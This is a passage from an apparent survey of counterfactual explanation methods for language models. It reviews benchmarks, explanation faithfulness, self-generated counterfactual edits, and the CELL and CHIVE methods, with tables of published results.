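Toker and colleagues call the measured effects exact because the random terms are fixed and GPT-4o generates text without random sampling. But even a language model that always picks the most likely word can write a noticeably different text when its instructions change slightly. The published examples contain many differences that don't follow from the changed concept.

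In one disease post, a psychiatric technician reports dizziness, fever and a slight general weakness. The counterfactual post should omit only the weakness. It omits the sentence about her fatigue, but it also adds that she finds her work fulfilling and that she can hardly keep up with the "youthful energy" of her niece and nephew. A classifier might well take that last complaint as a sign of weakness. In the nurse's interview, the counterfactual drops the name James and changes the nurse's career history. The man in the original had trained for a higher licence before he settled on his present one, while the woman in the counterfactual aimed for her present licence from the start.

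The measured effect includes the explained model's reaction to all of these details. It describes exactly how the output changed, but it is not an exact measure of the concept's effect as a reader would understand it. No explanation method could predict such details, so an error of 0 is probably unachievable, and nobody knows the lowest achievable error. One could estimate it by having GPT-4o write the same case twice, with a trivial difference in the instructions, and measuring how much the explained model's output changes.

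The stray changes also favour matching, which compares the original with other texts that GPT-4o wrote from the same set of templates and personas, whereas Gemini lightly edits the original. CEBaB similarly favours editing, because its references are themselves edits. The reversal between the two benchmarks may therefore have less to do with causality than with how each one produced its texts.

Toker and colleagues had 13 people check a sample of the texts. These reviewers found 94.2% of the concept values in the texts, though only 84.7% in the CVs, and rated the texts as fluent and coherent. They gave an average of 4.44 out of 5 when asked whether the same person could have written the counterfactual text in a parallel world. This is good evidence that the texts are usable, but a text and its counterfactual can get a high rating even if they differ in several irrelevant details.

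It also doesn't matter much for the test that the equations are unrealistic. Toker and colleagues rightly point out that an explanation has to describe the model being explained, whatever that model learned and wherever its texts came from. We don't yet know whether the methods would rank the same on texts written by people. Matching also needs a pool of labelled texts similar to the one being explained, which someone who wants to understand a single unusual decision may not have.

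### Do language models ignore race, gender and age?

Toker and colleagues also use the pairs to measure how strongly each model reacts to a concept. They add up the absolute effects on all the labels, which gives a number between 0 and 2. The second column of the table gives the same measure for the correct label under the equations.

| Concept | Equations | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
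| Violence: race | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Violence: gender | 1.27 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Violence: age | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Violence: department | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 1.20 |
| CVs: race | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CVs: gender | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| CVs: age | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| CVs: education | 1.36 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that proprietary language models are much less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to be. GPT-4o's results in the interviews fit this conclusion well. Its values for gender and age were low although its instructions told it to take gender, age and race into account. It reacted to the department about as strongly as the equations require.

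The rest of the evidence is weaker. GPT-4o, released in 2024, is the only proprietary model in the test. Llama-3.1's output changes little in response to any concept in the interviews, including the department, so its low values for race and gender don't indicate that it is especially insensitive to those two. For race in the interviews, GPT-4o has the highest value of all five models, well above the value given by the equations.

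Even that high value doesn't prove that GPT-4o uses race. In the equations, a higher code for race tends to put a nurse in a more dangerous department, which raises the violence value by 0.2 per step. The higher code also directly lowers the violence value by 0.2 per step, so the two effects largely cancel out. A model that responded to the department but not to race would leave out the direct effect, so it would appear more sensitive to race than the equations are.

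In the CVs, race affects an applicant's grade only through education, and GPT-4o's reaction to education is half as strong as the effect in the equations. We would therefore expect a weak reaction to race even without any special training. Its reaction to race is about two thirds as strong as in the equations, so it is reduced less than the reaction to education. To find out whether GPT-4o ignores race itself, one would have to measure the direct effect by changing the race in a CV and keeping the education the same.

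### Comparing a model's stated reasons with the effects

Language models often give reasons for their answers, and these reasons can be checked against measured effects. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) call an explanation incomplete if it omits a concept that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites one that did not.

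An example from earlier research by Katie Matton and colleagues shows how an explanation can be incomplete. GPT-3.5 had to choose the better nurse from two candidates, a man of 54 (A) and a woman of 26 (B). It chose A in 26% of 100 trials. When the candidates' genders were swapped and everything else stayed the same, it chose A in 70%. None of its explanations gave gender as a reason, although 62% mentioned age in the first version.

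To turn this into a measure, Luo and colleagues compute two numbers for each concept:

- The **causal effect** is the distance between the model's answers before and after the change of concept. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of each answer, so for the nurses it is (0.44 + 0.44)/2 = 0.44.
- The **explanation-implied effect** is the share of explanations that credit the concept, which is 0 for gender.

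The correlation r between the two numbers across concepts is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that affect the answer. The method doesn't need a fixed list of suspicious concepts, because another language model extracts the concepts from the question.

Luo and colleagues also propose a remedy for incomplete explanations, the removal wrapper. The language model first answers the question and explains its answer. A second language model then finds the concepts that the explanation doesn't include as reasons and deletes them from the question. The first model answers the shortened question in a new conversation, and the user sees only this second answer and its explanation. If the first explanation of the choice between the nurses didn't include gender as a reason, and the deletion was complete, the second answer can't depend on gender.

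They tested this on BBQ, a collection of questions designed to bring out social stereotypes. One item describes two women on a conference panel. Person 1 uses a wheelchair and was taking notes, and Person 2 has blonde hair and was confidently answering questions. The model is asked who knew the material, and one of the options is "cannot answer". They used 100 of the 2,592 items and collected 30 answers to each version of a question. The table gives the correlation r. The last column is for the wrapper combined with an older technique that splits a question into parts and has the model answer each in a separate conversation.

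| Model | Untreated | Removal | Removal and splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.890 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.803 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.819 | 0.801 |

All the changes are in the right direction, but the intervals around these values are wide and overlap, even for Gemma (0.38 to 0.83 untreated, 0.56 to 1.06 with removal). A larger sample would show whether the improvement is real.

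Luo and colleagues also counted hidden concepts, which have a much larger effect than the explanations implied. For Qwen3.5-27B, removal reduced the number from 12 to 6. For Qwen3.5-9B, the number didn't fall, because the model's explanations cite different concepts each time it answers the same question. The wrapper then deletes different things each time, which creates about as many hidden concepts as it removes.

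The test is also less independent than it should be, because the wrapper and the measurement both use the same language model, Qwen3.5-27B, to identify which concepts an explanation credits. If the model fails to detect that an explanation credits someone's age, the wrapper deletes the age. The measurement then finds no effect of age and may well miss the credit again, in which case the explanation counts as faithful.

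Deletion has the same problem as the other edits when concepts depend on each other. Luo and colleagues treat concepts as independent and acknowledge that removing one can change the meaning of the remaining text. The wrapper may also delete a relevant fact, such as a candidate's experience, only because it was missing from the first explanation.

The measurement is more useful than the remedy for someone who wants to understand a decision. The wrapper replaces the original answer with one that is less likely to depend on unmentioned concepts, and it explains only the new answer. Swapping the two nurses' genders and asking again revealed the role of gender in the original decision, which the applicant who lost could not learn from the wrapper's explanation.

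## Language models asked what would change their own answer

A nurse whose application a language model has rejected could ask it what changes would have led to a different decision. If the model replies with an edited version of her application, that version is a self-generated counterfactual. It is easier to check than a reason given in prose, because anyone can submit the edited application and see whether the decision changes.

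### Answer, edit, answer again

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, proposed this check for language models. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, applied it to six more collections of texts. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model gets a text and answers a question about it.
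2. The user asks it to edit the text so that it would have given a particular other answer.
3. In a new conversation, the same model gets the edited text and the original question. The edit is valid if the model now gives the answer the user asked for.

In one example, Llama 2 answers no when asked whether a candidate is a good fit for a post as a senior software engineer. When asked for an edit of at most five words that would change its answer to yes, it replaces "Bachelor in Biology" with "BSc in CS". In a new conversation, it answers yes for the edited résumé. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the biology degree was the reason for the rejection. Like any flip test, this one shows only that the answer depended on the degree, given the rest of the résumé.

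The conversation must be new because the old one contains the answer the user wants. If the request is still in the conversation, the model may simply repeat that answer without judging the edited text. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues ran the last step in both a new conversation and the old one. On school maths problems, Mistral Small never gave the intended answer in a new conversation, but gave it 86% of the time in the old one. When Llama 3.3 70B guessed people's incomes from census data, the share of valid edits was 67% in a new conversation and 99% in the old one. The effect was reversed for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on short film reviews, where the rate was 92% in a new conversation and 54% in the old one.

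Llama 3.1 70B failed to edit one of the maths problems correctly. In the problem, a box holds 2 pounds of jelly beans. Adding brownies triples the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans go in, and gummy worms double the total to 16 pounds. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, the model changed the first 2 pounds to 3. That makes the correct answer 22, and in a new conversation the model answered 26. Starting with 3.5 pounds would have worked. The models had to answer without writing out their working, so their success rates in maths, between 0% and 13%, partly measure mental arithmetic.

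A model can also pass the test without using any information about its own workings. Madsen and colleagues point out that it only has to imitate people well enough when it classifies and when it edits. A model that can write a review most readers would call positive will probably classify that review as positive too. Even so, the older models they tested often failed. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B gave consistently valid edits only for film reviews, and Falcon did badly on all four tasks.

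### Tasks small enough to try every input

A model can always flip its answer by rewriting the whole text, so a test should check that an edit is small as well as valid (that it flips the answer). This is hard to check for a long review, because nobody knows the smallest edit that would work. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this problem by using tasks with few enough possible inputs to try them all.

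One task is to judge whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given only its floor area (20 possible values) and its number of bedrooms (1 to 5), bathrooms (1 to 4) and floors (1 to 4). A template turns each of the 1,600 possible houses into a short description, and the model answers the question for every one. For any house, the researchers can then look up the most similar one that gets the other answer.

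The second task is to judge from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000, and it has 1,920 possible inputs. The third is to judge from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol whether a patient has heart disease, and it has 1,936. The model's answers don't need to be correct, since the edits are supposed to explain whatever answers it gives.

The researchers measure similarity with Gower's distance, which is the average change across the p features, each as a share of that feature's full range:

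d(z, z′) = (1/p) Σ_k |z_k − z′_k| / range_k

A change of sex counts as 1. If z is the original input, z′ the model's edit and z* the nearest input that gets the other answer, then

excess distance = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*)

A value of 0 means that no smaller edit would have worked, and the maximum is 1.

For example, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion parameters valued a house with 8,000 square feet, one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors at more than $1.5 million. When asked for a house that it would value below that price, it proposed one with 2,000 square feet, one bedroom, two bathrooms and two floors. The area changes by 6,000 square feet out of a range of 9,500, the bathrooms by two out of three and the floors by one out of three, so the distance between the houses is (0.63 + 0 + 0.67 + 0.33)/4 = 0.41. If the nearest house that the model values below $1.5 million were the original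 house with 6,000 square feet, its distance from the original would be 0.05. The model's edit, if valid, would then have an excess distance of 0.36, and most of the change would be unnecessary.

### Too far or not far enough

Mayne and colleagues asked for the edits in two ways. In the first, they didn't mention the size of the edit. In the second, they asked for the smallest change that would alter the model's decision, one that fell just across its "internal decision boundary", and explained how to compute Gower's distance. The table shows the percentage of valid edits without and with the request for a minimal change.

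| Model | Income, without | Income, with | House prices, without | House prices, with | Heart disease, without | Heart disease, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99 | 50 | 100 | 15 | 100 | 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 15 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89 | 11 | 92 | 13 | 94 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93 | 10 | 78 | 21 | 91 | 25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 67 | 100 | 18 | 100 | 23 |
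| GPT-4.1 | 99 | 52 | 100 | 19 | 100 | 19 |
| o3 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 32 |

Without the request, nearly all edits were valid but much too large. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 always made valid edits, with average excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When o3 had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house available, with every feature at its maximum. That edit is certain to work, but the user can't learn from it where between the two houses o3's answer changes.

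With the request, the models changed too little. Average validity fell from 97% to 36% on the income task, and to 20% and 27% on the other two. These failures are worse than the oversized edits because they are false statements about the model. For example, a doctor might read in a model's explanation that it would have classified a patient as healthy if their blood pressure had been 120 instead of 135. If the model would actually have required 110, the doctor may aim for the wrong target.

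The valid edits were now close to the smallest possible, with average excess distances between 0.005 and 0.071. But these averages exclude every failed edit. A small edit works mainly when the original input is already near the decision boundary, so the low values are weak evidence that the models had located the boundary. The share of all inputs for which a model found a smallest possible edit is a better measure, and it averaged only 15%. The highest share for any model on any task was 31.5%, by Gemma 2 on the income task.

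The pattern was much the same when the researchers tried 20 other wordings of each request, three other measures of distance, and some randomness in the models' answers. They tested the wordings and distances only with Llama 3.3 70B.

### Why the models miss the boundary

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause by testing three things a model would need.

Testing whether a model's edit changes its own answer requires a stable decision boundary. If small changes in the question's wording moved the boundary, an edit might fail because of the wording. To check this, the researchers put the income question to Llama 3.3 70B in 50 wordings. Its answers varied only slightly, and 91.4% of its invalid edits were invalid in all 50 versions. For this model and task, an unstable boundary explains few of the failures.

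The models also have to compare distances. In a separate test, they had to pick which of four houses was closest to a given one. The two DeepSeek models and o3, which reason at length before answering, were right in 99% to 100% of cases, and the other four in 58% to 72%. Poor arithmetic may have held some models back, but it can't explain the failures of o3. It doesn't seem to be decisive for the others either, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right only 71% of the time and still had the most valid edits on the income task.

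The remaining factor is the model's ability to predict its own answers. The researchers read 30 of the 70B DeepSeek model's reasoning texts on house prices, and none explicitly addressed how the model itself would judge the edited house. The model relied on general knowledge, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price. The researchers then gave it a six-step plan with instructions to predict its own answer for at least five candidate houses before choosing one. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the average excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033.

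This makes failed self-prediction the most likely cause, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers say that the predictions were often wrong but did not count how often. In the one reasoning text they publish from this experiment, the model predicts its own answer for only one house instead of five. They could measure self-prediction directly by asking a model what it would answer for a given house and comparing its reply with its recorded answer, which they already have for all 1,600 houses.

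Some researchers suspect that ordinary training never rewards a model for knowing how it would behave in another conversation. Others have started to reward this by training models to predict which edits would change their answers, as in *Introspective Coupling* (2026) and *Would this change your answer?* (2026). Search programs like MiCE and iFlip don't need a model to have this ability, because they run the model being explained on each edit they try.

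### Do larger models do better?

A study from September 2026 gives a more favourable picture. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten open models from two families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, on film reviews and on textual inference with only two labels (the premise implies the hypothesis or it doesn't). They always asked for a minimal edit, but in three ways:

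- The **plain** request gives the model the text and its label in a new conversation.
- The **history** version makes the request in the conversation in which the model chose the label.
- The **rationale** version first asks for the words that caused the label, then tells the model to change only some of those words.

The table shows the flip rates in percent.

| Model | Films, plain | Films, history | Films, rationale | Inference, plain | Inference, history | Inference, rationale |
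|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3 | 6 | 4 | 22 | 26 | 11 |
| Llama 3B | 44 | 48 | 46 | 21 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama 8B | 80 | 97 | 94 | 65 | 61 | 64 |
| Llama 70B | 82 | 96 | 89 | 87 | 91 | 87 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17 | 9 | 12 | 53 | 46 | 55 |
| Qwen 3B | 22 | 28 | 29 | 55 | 65 | 72 |
| Qwen 7B | 65 | 75 | 81 | 80 | 87 | 85 |
| Qwen 14B | 81 | 86 | 74 | 84 | 92 | 84 |
| Qwen 32B | 92 | 94 | 82 | 95 | 96 | 90 |
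| Qwen 72B | 94 | 85 | 83 | 94 | 95 | 92 |

Larger models flip their own labels more often. In a regression that accounts for the task, the model family and the type of request, each doubling in size adds about 12 percentage points to the flip rate. This is an average over a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. Llama's size doubles about three times from 8B to 70B, which at the average rate would add about 37 points, but its flip rate on films with the plain request rose by only two.

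Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tend to produce more valid edits, which would contradict this, but their results don't support that claim. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on six collections. With their simpler request, the larger model produced more valid edits in 12 of the 18 comparisons and fewer in five.

To measure how human the edits look, Kalyvas and colleagues also took texts in which people had marked the passages that justify the label, and computed the share of a model's changes that fell inside those passages. The rationale version had the highest share in 15 of 20 comparisons and preserved most of the original text in 15. But they say it flips fewer labels, and conclude that asking for reasons can make an explanation look better while making it less faithful.

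That is true compared with the history version, which averaged 65% over all models and tasks, while the rationale version averaged 63%. But the plain request averaged 62%, and the rationale version beat it in 11 of 20 comparisons. Only the three largest Qwen models did clearly worse with the rationale version, flipping fewer labels than with the plain request on both tasks. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues had found similarly mixed effects. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B for its reasons first, the share of its edits that were valid fell from 90% to 47% on a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, but rose from 88% to 93% on tweets about finance.

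### How far the two results conflict

Both groups asked for minimal edits. In one study the large models flipped at least 74% of the labels, but in the other no model flipped more than 67%, and most flipped far fewer. The choice of models can't be the main reason for the difference, because Llama 3.1 70B flipped 82% of the film reviews with the plain request, while its close successor Llama 3.3 70B flipped between 10% and 25% on the three tabular tasks.

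The tasks differ in how much a model has to know about itself. To turn a negative review into a positive one, it needs only general knowledge of English, because replacing "dull" with "engaging" goes well past the boundary of almost any classifier. A model can also know that a smaller house costs less, but it can't work out from general knowledge whether a particular model's limit is 6,000 or 7,000 square feet. It may therefore know in which direction to change a text without knowing how far.

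The requests also differ in what counts as "minimal". Mayne and colleagues asked for an input just across the boundary, while Kalyvas and colleagues asked for an edit to the words that are "crucial for classification". Replacing a harsh word with an enthusiastic one satisfies the second request even if the new text is far past the boundary.

Their measure also can't detect overshooting. It gives the share of the original text that survives, and they say explicitly that preserving text doesn't make an edit the smallest possible. With the plain request, Qwen 72B's edits preserved 78% of a film review by this measure. That is excellent if the smallest working edit changed 20% of the review, but as excessive as o3's changes to the houses if changing 5% would have been enough. The tabular tasks were designed to test whether an edit is the smallest possible.

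The two studies disagree less about model size than they seem to. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success, but the smallest model they tested has 27 billion parameters, and most of the improvement in the other study happens below that size.

Kalyvas and colleagues conclude from high flip rates that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own predictions, but their experiment doesn't rule out that these models have a better command of language. The plain request refers only to "the classifier", so the model doesn't learn that this means itself. To test the conclusion, one could give each model's edits to the other models, as iFlip did with a second classifier. If Qwen's edits flip Llama's labels as often as they flip Qwen's own, they show no special knowledge of Qwen.

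A language task with a known smallest edit would also help. For example, a restaurant review template with four aspects and five possible words for each, from "dreadful" to "superb", allows only 625 reviews. A researcher could run a model on all of them, as with the houses, and see whether it still overshoots or falls short when the inputs are opinions instead of numbers.

### Changing the facts of a medical case

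A doctor who uses a language model has good reason to ask which finding would have changed its answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) tested six models on 150 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. After answering each question, the model was asked to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make another option correct, then answer the rewritten question. An edit counted as valid if the model chose the intended option, the change was limited in scope, and a language model judged it plausible.

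In one question, a 50 kg man needs a first dose of the blood thinner heparin. MedGemma correctly answered 1,500 units, which is his weight times 60 mL per kilogram times the target concentration of 0.5 units per mL. To make 3,000 units the right answer, it changed his weight to 100 kg, and it then chose 3,000 units. In another question, GPT-4o mini tried to change the answer about a patient's bowel disease by changing the patient from a man to a woman, but the answer stayed the same.

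Only 228 of the 900 edits were valid, or 25.3%.

| Model | Correct answers | Valid edits |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% |

MedGemma, Google's medical model, produced 95 of the valid edits. The other five models together managed 18%. The DeepSeek model answered more than four in five questions correctly but produced a valid edit for only one in ten, so a model's exam score does not reliably predict whether it can identify what would change its answer.

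The failures resemble those on the tabular tasks. In 43% of all attempts, the model proposed a reasonable change that left its answer the same, and in 19% it changed more of the case than necessary. In most of the remaining failures, it asserted the new answer without changing any clinical facts.

The 25% rate probably makes the models look worse than they are, because the other option was the first one on the list that differed from the model's answer. Sometimes no small, realistic change could make that option correct. For example, the heparin question also offered 30 units, which would be the right dose only for a patient who weighs 1 kg.

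The results also depend partly on chance, because the models answered with some randomness and the same edit might have had a different effect on a second attempt. The plausibility judgments are another weakness, since GPT-4o mini assessed 837 of the 900 edits, including many of its own, and no clinician checked any of them. Purkayastha and colleagues therefore present the test as a way to find cases that need a closer look, not as a measure of whether a model is safe to use.

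### How old the tested models are

Language models change quickly, so the release dates matter for how far these results still apply.

| Study | Models and release dates |
|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues | Falcon 7B and 40B (May 2023), Llama 2 7B and 70B (July 2023), Mistral 7B (September 2023) |
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | Mistral 7B v0.3 (May 2024), Gemma 2 9B and 27B (June 2024), Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024), Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024), DeepSeek-R1 32B and Mistral Small (January 2025) |
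| Mayne and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B (June 2024), Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024), DeepSeek-R1 32B and 70B (January 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), GPT-4.1 and o3 (April 2025) |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B (July 2024), Llama 3.2 1B and 3B (September 2024), six sizes of Qwen 2.5 (September 2024) |
| Purkayastha and colleagues | OpenBioLLM 8B (April 2024), GPT-4o mini (July 2024), DeepSeek-R1 32B (January 2025), MedGemma 27B (May 2025), GLM-4.7 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 (apparently early 2026) |

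Of these five studies, only the clinical one includes models from 2026. MiniMax M2.5 produced only slightly more valid edits than GPT-4o mini, and GLM-4.7 Flash produced fewer than half as many. But neither is among the strongest models of the year, and nobody knows the smallest valid edit for a medical case. The trade-off between validity and minimality is therefore well established for models released up to April 2025, but whether it holds for the much stronger models released since is an open question.

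The older results don't clearly show whether longer reasoning helps. When asked for a minimal change to a house, o3 produced almost twice as many valid edits as the next best model, perhaps because of its longer reasoning. But on the income task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning did better than o3. The experiment would not be difficult to repeat, since the runs with the four open models took only about 20 hours on four graphics processors.

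## CELL and CHIVE: explaining free-form answers and testing whether the explanation predicts

You can easily see whether an edit to a multiple-choice question has changed a language model's answer. But when the model answers an open question with a paragraph, almost any edit to the question will change some of the words. To explain such an answer contrastively, you first have to decide which differences count as a flip.

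Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. CELL, a method from IBM, supplies a rule for which differences count. CHIVE, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, measures how often a behaviour occurs across many answers.

### A score in place of a label

Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, replace the label with a scoring function g, which compares the new answer with the old one. If x₀ is the original prompt and LLM(x) is the language model's answer to a prompt x, CELL looks for

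x* = the x that minimises f(x₀, x), subject to g(x₀, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ

Here f counts how many pieces of the prompt the program has replaced, and δ is a threshold. The formula has the same form as the one by Wachter and colleagues, except that the foil is now any answer with a score of at least δ. The researchers tried three scoring functions:

- **Contradiction:** a textual inference model estimates the probability that the new answer contradicts the old one. The program subtracts the probability that the old answer contradicts itself, which should be close to zero.
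- **Preference:** a model trained to predict how helpful answers are rates both of them, and the score is the difference between the ratings.
- **Word overlap:** the score is 0.2a + 0.8(1 − b), where a is the overlap in wording between the two prompts and b is the overlap between the two answers.

The choice of function can change the explanation completely. Suppose someone asks, "Should I book a table if the food is bland but the service is warm?" and the model answers, "Yes, book a table, because warm service makes up for bland food." The table shows three made-up edits and whether each would probably count as a flip.

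| Edit to the question | New answer | Contradiction | Preference | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bland" → "awful" | No, don't book a table, because warm service doesn't make up for awful food. | yes | no | no |
| "Should I" → "Would you" | I'd go. Friendly waiters matter more than seasoning. | no | no | yes |
| add "Answer in one word." | Yes. | no | yes | yes |

Only the first edit shows what would have changed the advice. The second changes the answer's wording but not the advice, so it is a poor explanation for someone deciding where to eat.

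An edit that changes the question can also change the scores, even if the model's opinion stays the same. In one published example, the prompt asked Llama 3.1 8B about the worst part of its job. When CELL replaced "worst" with "most important", the model gave an informative answer that contradicted its original one. Luss and colleagues attribute the difference to guardrails. But the contradiction score compares the answers without the questions, and two different questions can properly get incompatible answers. The preference score has a similar problem because it rates the new answer as a reply to the original prompt. Luss and colleagues describe one case in which changing a single word made the answer less helpful because the model was now answering a different question.

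### Searching with a limited number of calls

CELL splits the prompt into pieces of one, two or three words, hides some of them and has T5 fill the gaps. Unlike MiCE, it doesn't train T5 for the task.

The simpler version, m-CELL, extends the search that CAT uses. It replaces each piece in turn, runs the language model on every altered prompt and keeps the prompt with the highest score. If that score is below δ, it repeats the search on that prompt with the remaining pieces. With n pieces, this can take n(n + 1)/2 calls to the language model. If each word is a piece, that is 55 calls for a ten-word question and 45,150 for a 300-word document.

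The full version works within a fixed budget of calls:

1. It creates several altered prompts, some from the original and some by changing earlier attempts further.
2. It makes a few new versions of each, runs the language model on them and scores the answers.
3. It continues with the best of these, keeping half as many prompts as before and making about twice as many versions of each.
4. It stops when a score reaches δ, or when the budget runs out.

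On news articles that the language model had to summarise, the number of calls levelled off as the articles got longer.

The main tests used 500 prompts from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of questions that raise moral issues. The table gives CELL's results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the number of words changed shown as a share of the prompt's length.

| Words per piece | Flip rate, preference | Words changed, preference | Flip rate, contradiction | Words changed, contradiction |
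|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 16% | 58% | 19% |
| 2 | 95% | 21% | 71% | 26% |
| 3 | 95% | 29% | 68% | 32% |

Getting a less helpful answer is evidently easier than getting a contradictory one, so some prompts have an explanation under one score but not the other. The contradiction rates were 8 to 10 points higher for the 70B version of Llama.

Luss and colleagues also compared CELL with simply instructing Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite the prompt so that it would get a contradictory answer. CELL's edits led to a contradiction in 75% to 85% of cases, compared with 12% to 15% for the instruction. But CELL scores many attempts and the instruction produces only one, so the difference reflects the value of repeated testing more than the edits themselves.

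The researchers ran this comparison at seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. CELL's rate rose from 75% at the lowest temperature to 84% at the highest, while the instruction's rate barely moved. This may be a reason for caution, although the researchers present it as a sign of robustness. CELL's search runs the model on many prompts and picks the answer with the highest score, so the more the answers vary by chance, the more contradictions it will find by chance.

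### Why one changed answer proves little

Suppose a chatbot answers the question about the restaurant with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. Someone gets a "yes", changes "warm" to "friendly", and asks again. Even if the edit makes no difference, the second answer will be "no" 30% of the time. A program that tries ten such edits has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of finding at least one apparent flip.

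Suppose another edit matters and lowers the share of "yes" from 70% to 40%. A single new answer will then be "no" 60% of the time, twice as often as with the useless edit. One "no" is therefore only weak evidence that an edit matters.

The remedy is to compare rates. If p and q are the true shares of "yes" before and after the edit, and one collects n answers to each version, the measured difference has a standard deviation of

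√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

If an edit has no effect and the rate is 70%, the standard error of the measured change is about 20 percentage points with ten answers per text and 12 with thirty. A measured change of 15 points could easily be due to chance, even with thirty answers, but a change of 50 points almost certainly isn't.

One could also make the model always choose its most likely word. Its answers would then be repeatable, but the explanation would cover only that one answer, and chatbot users usually get randomly chosen ones.

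### From a surprising answer to a cause

*Would this change your answer?*, by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). CHIVE looks for behaviour that needs explaining and then compares rates to find the cause:

1. The explained model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
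2. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out surprising behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer, and this question stays the same from then on.
3. Opus edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and sees how the rate has changed. It decides what to try next, usually runs 10 to 15 such experiments, and writes a report on the causes it found and the ones it rejected.
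4. A language model judges how well the experiments support the report, and the researchers discard reports with low marks.

An investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for Opus.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script with a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". For randomNum(10, 2), this gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually traced the steps correctly but then said the result lay between 2 and 9. The table shows how often it misstated the range after each edit.

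| Version of the prompt | Wrong range |
|---|---|
| original, with "max" and "min" | 87% |
| names changed to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| only "max" changed, to "a" | 17% |
| only "min" changed, to "offset" | 7% |
| names changed to "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| names changed to "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| names changed to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
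| comment added that explains what the two numbers do | 73% |
| user asks Gemma to find bugs | 43% |

A method like MiCE might have stopped after changing "min" to "offset", and a reader would have blamed the errors on "min". The other rows show that "min" causes few errors without "max". They also test several wordings, which CAT and CLoVE don't do. When "upper" and "lower" replace "max" and "min", the idea stays the same and more than half of the errors remain. Most of the errors disappear with "multiplier" and "offset", which drop the idea. So the idea of two limits matters, though the words "max" and "min" seem to add to its effect.

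The written report is less reliable than the measurements. It rejects the hypothesis that Gemma avoided criticizing the code to stay helpful, even though asking it to look for bugs halved the error rate. In its post introducing CHIVE, Anthropic calls the explanations often compelling but does not treat them as ground truth.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore use individual claims for their tests, each saying that a particular edit would change a behaviour's rate by at least 30 points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they exclude claims in between.

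They also keep only claims with a concrete cause, an edit that changes one thing, and a result that a second run confirmed. These filters, together with balancing true and false claims, left 1,294 of 4,433 claims for Gemma. The tests thus cover behaviour that has a fairly clean explanation, which much behaviour lacks.

CHIVE can also reveal when a model's reasoning misidentifies why it made a choice. When a user asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* all 30 times, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and after CHIVE moved it to the end, the model chose it only 4 times out of 30.

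### Can a reader predict the next answer?

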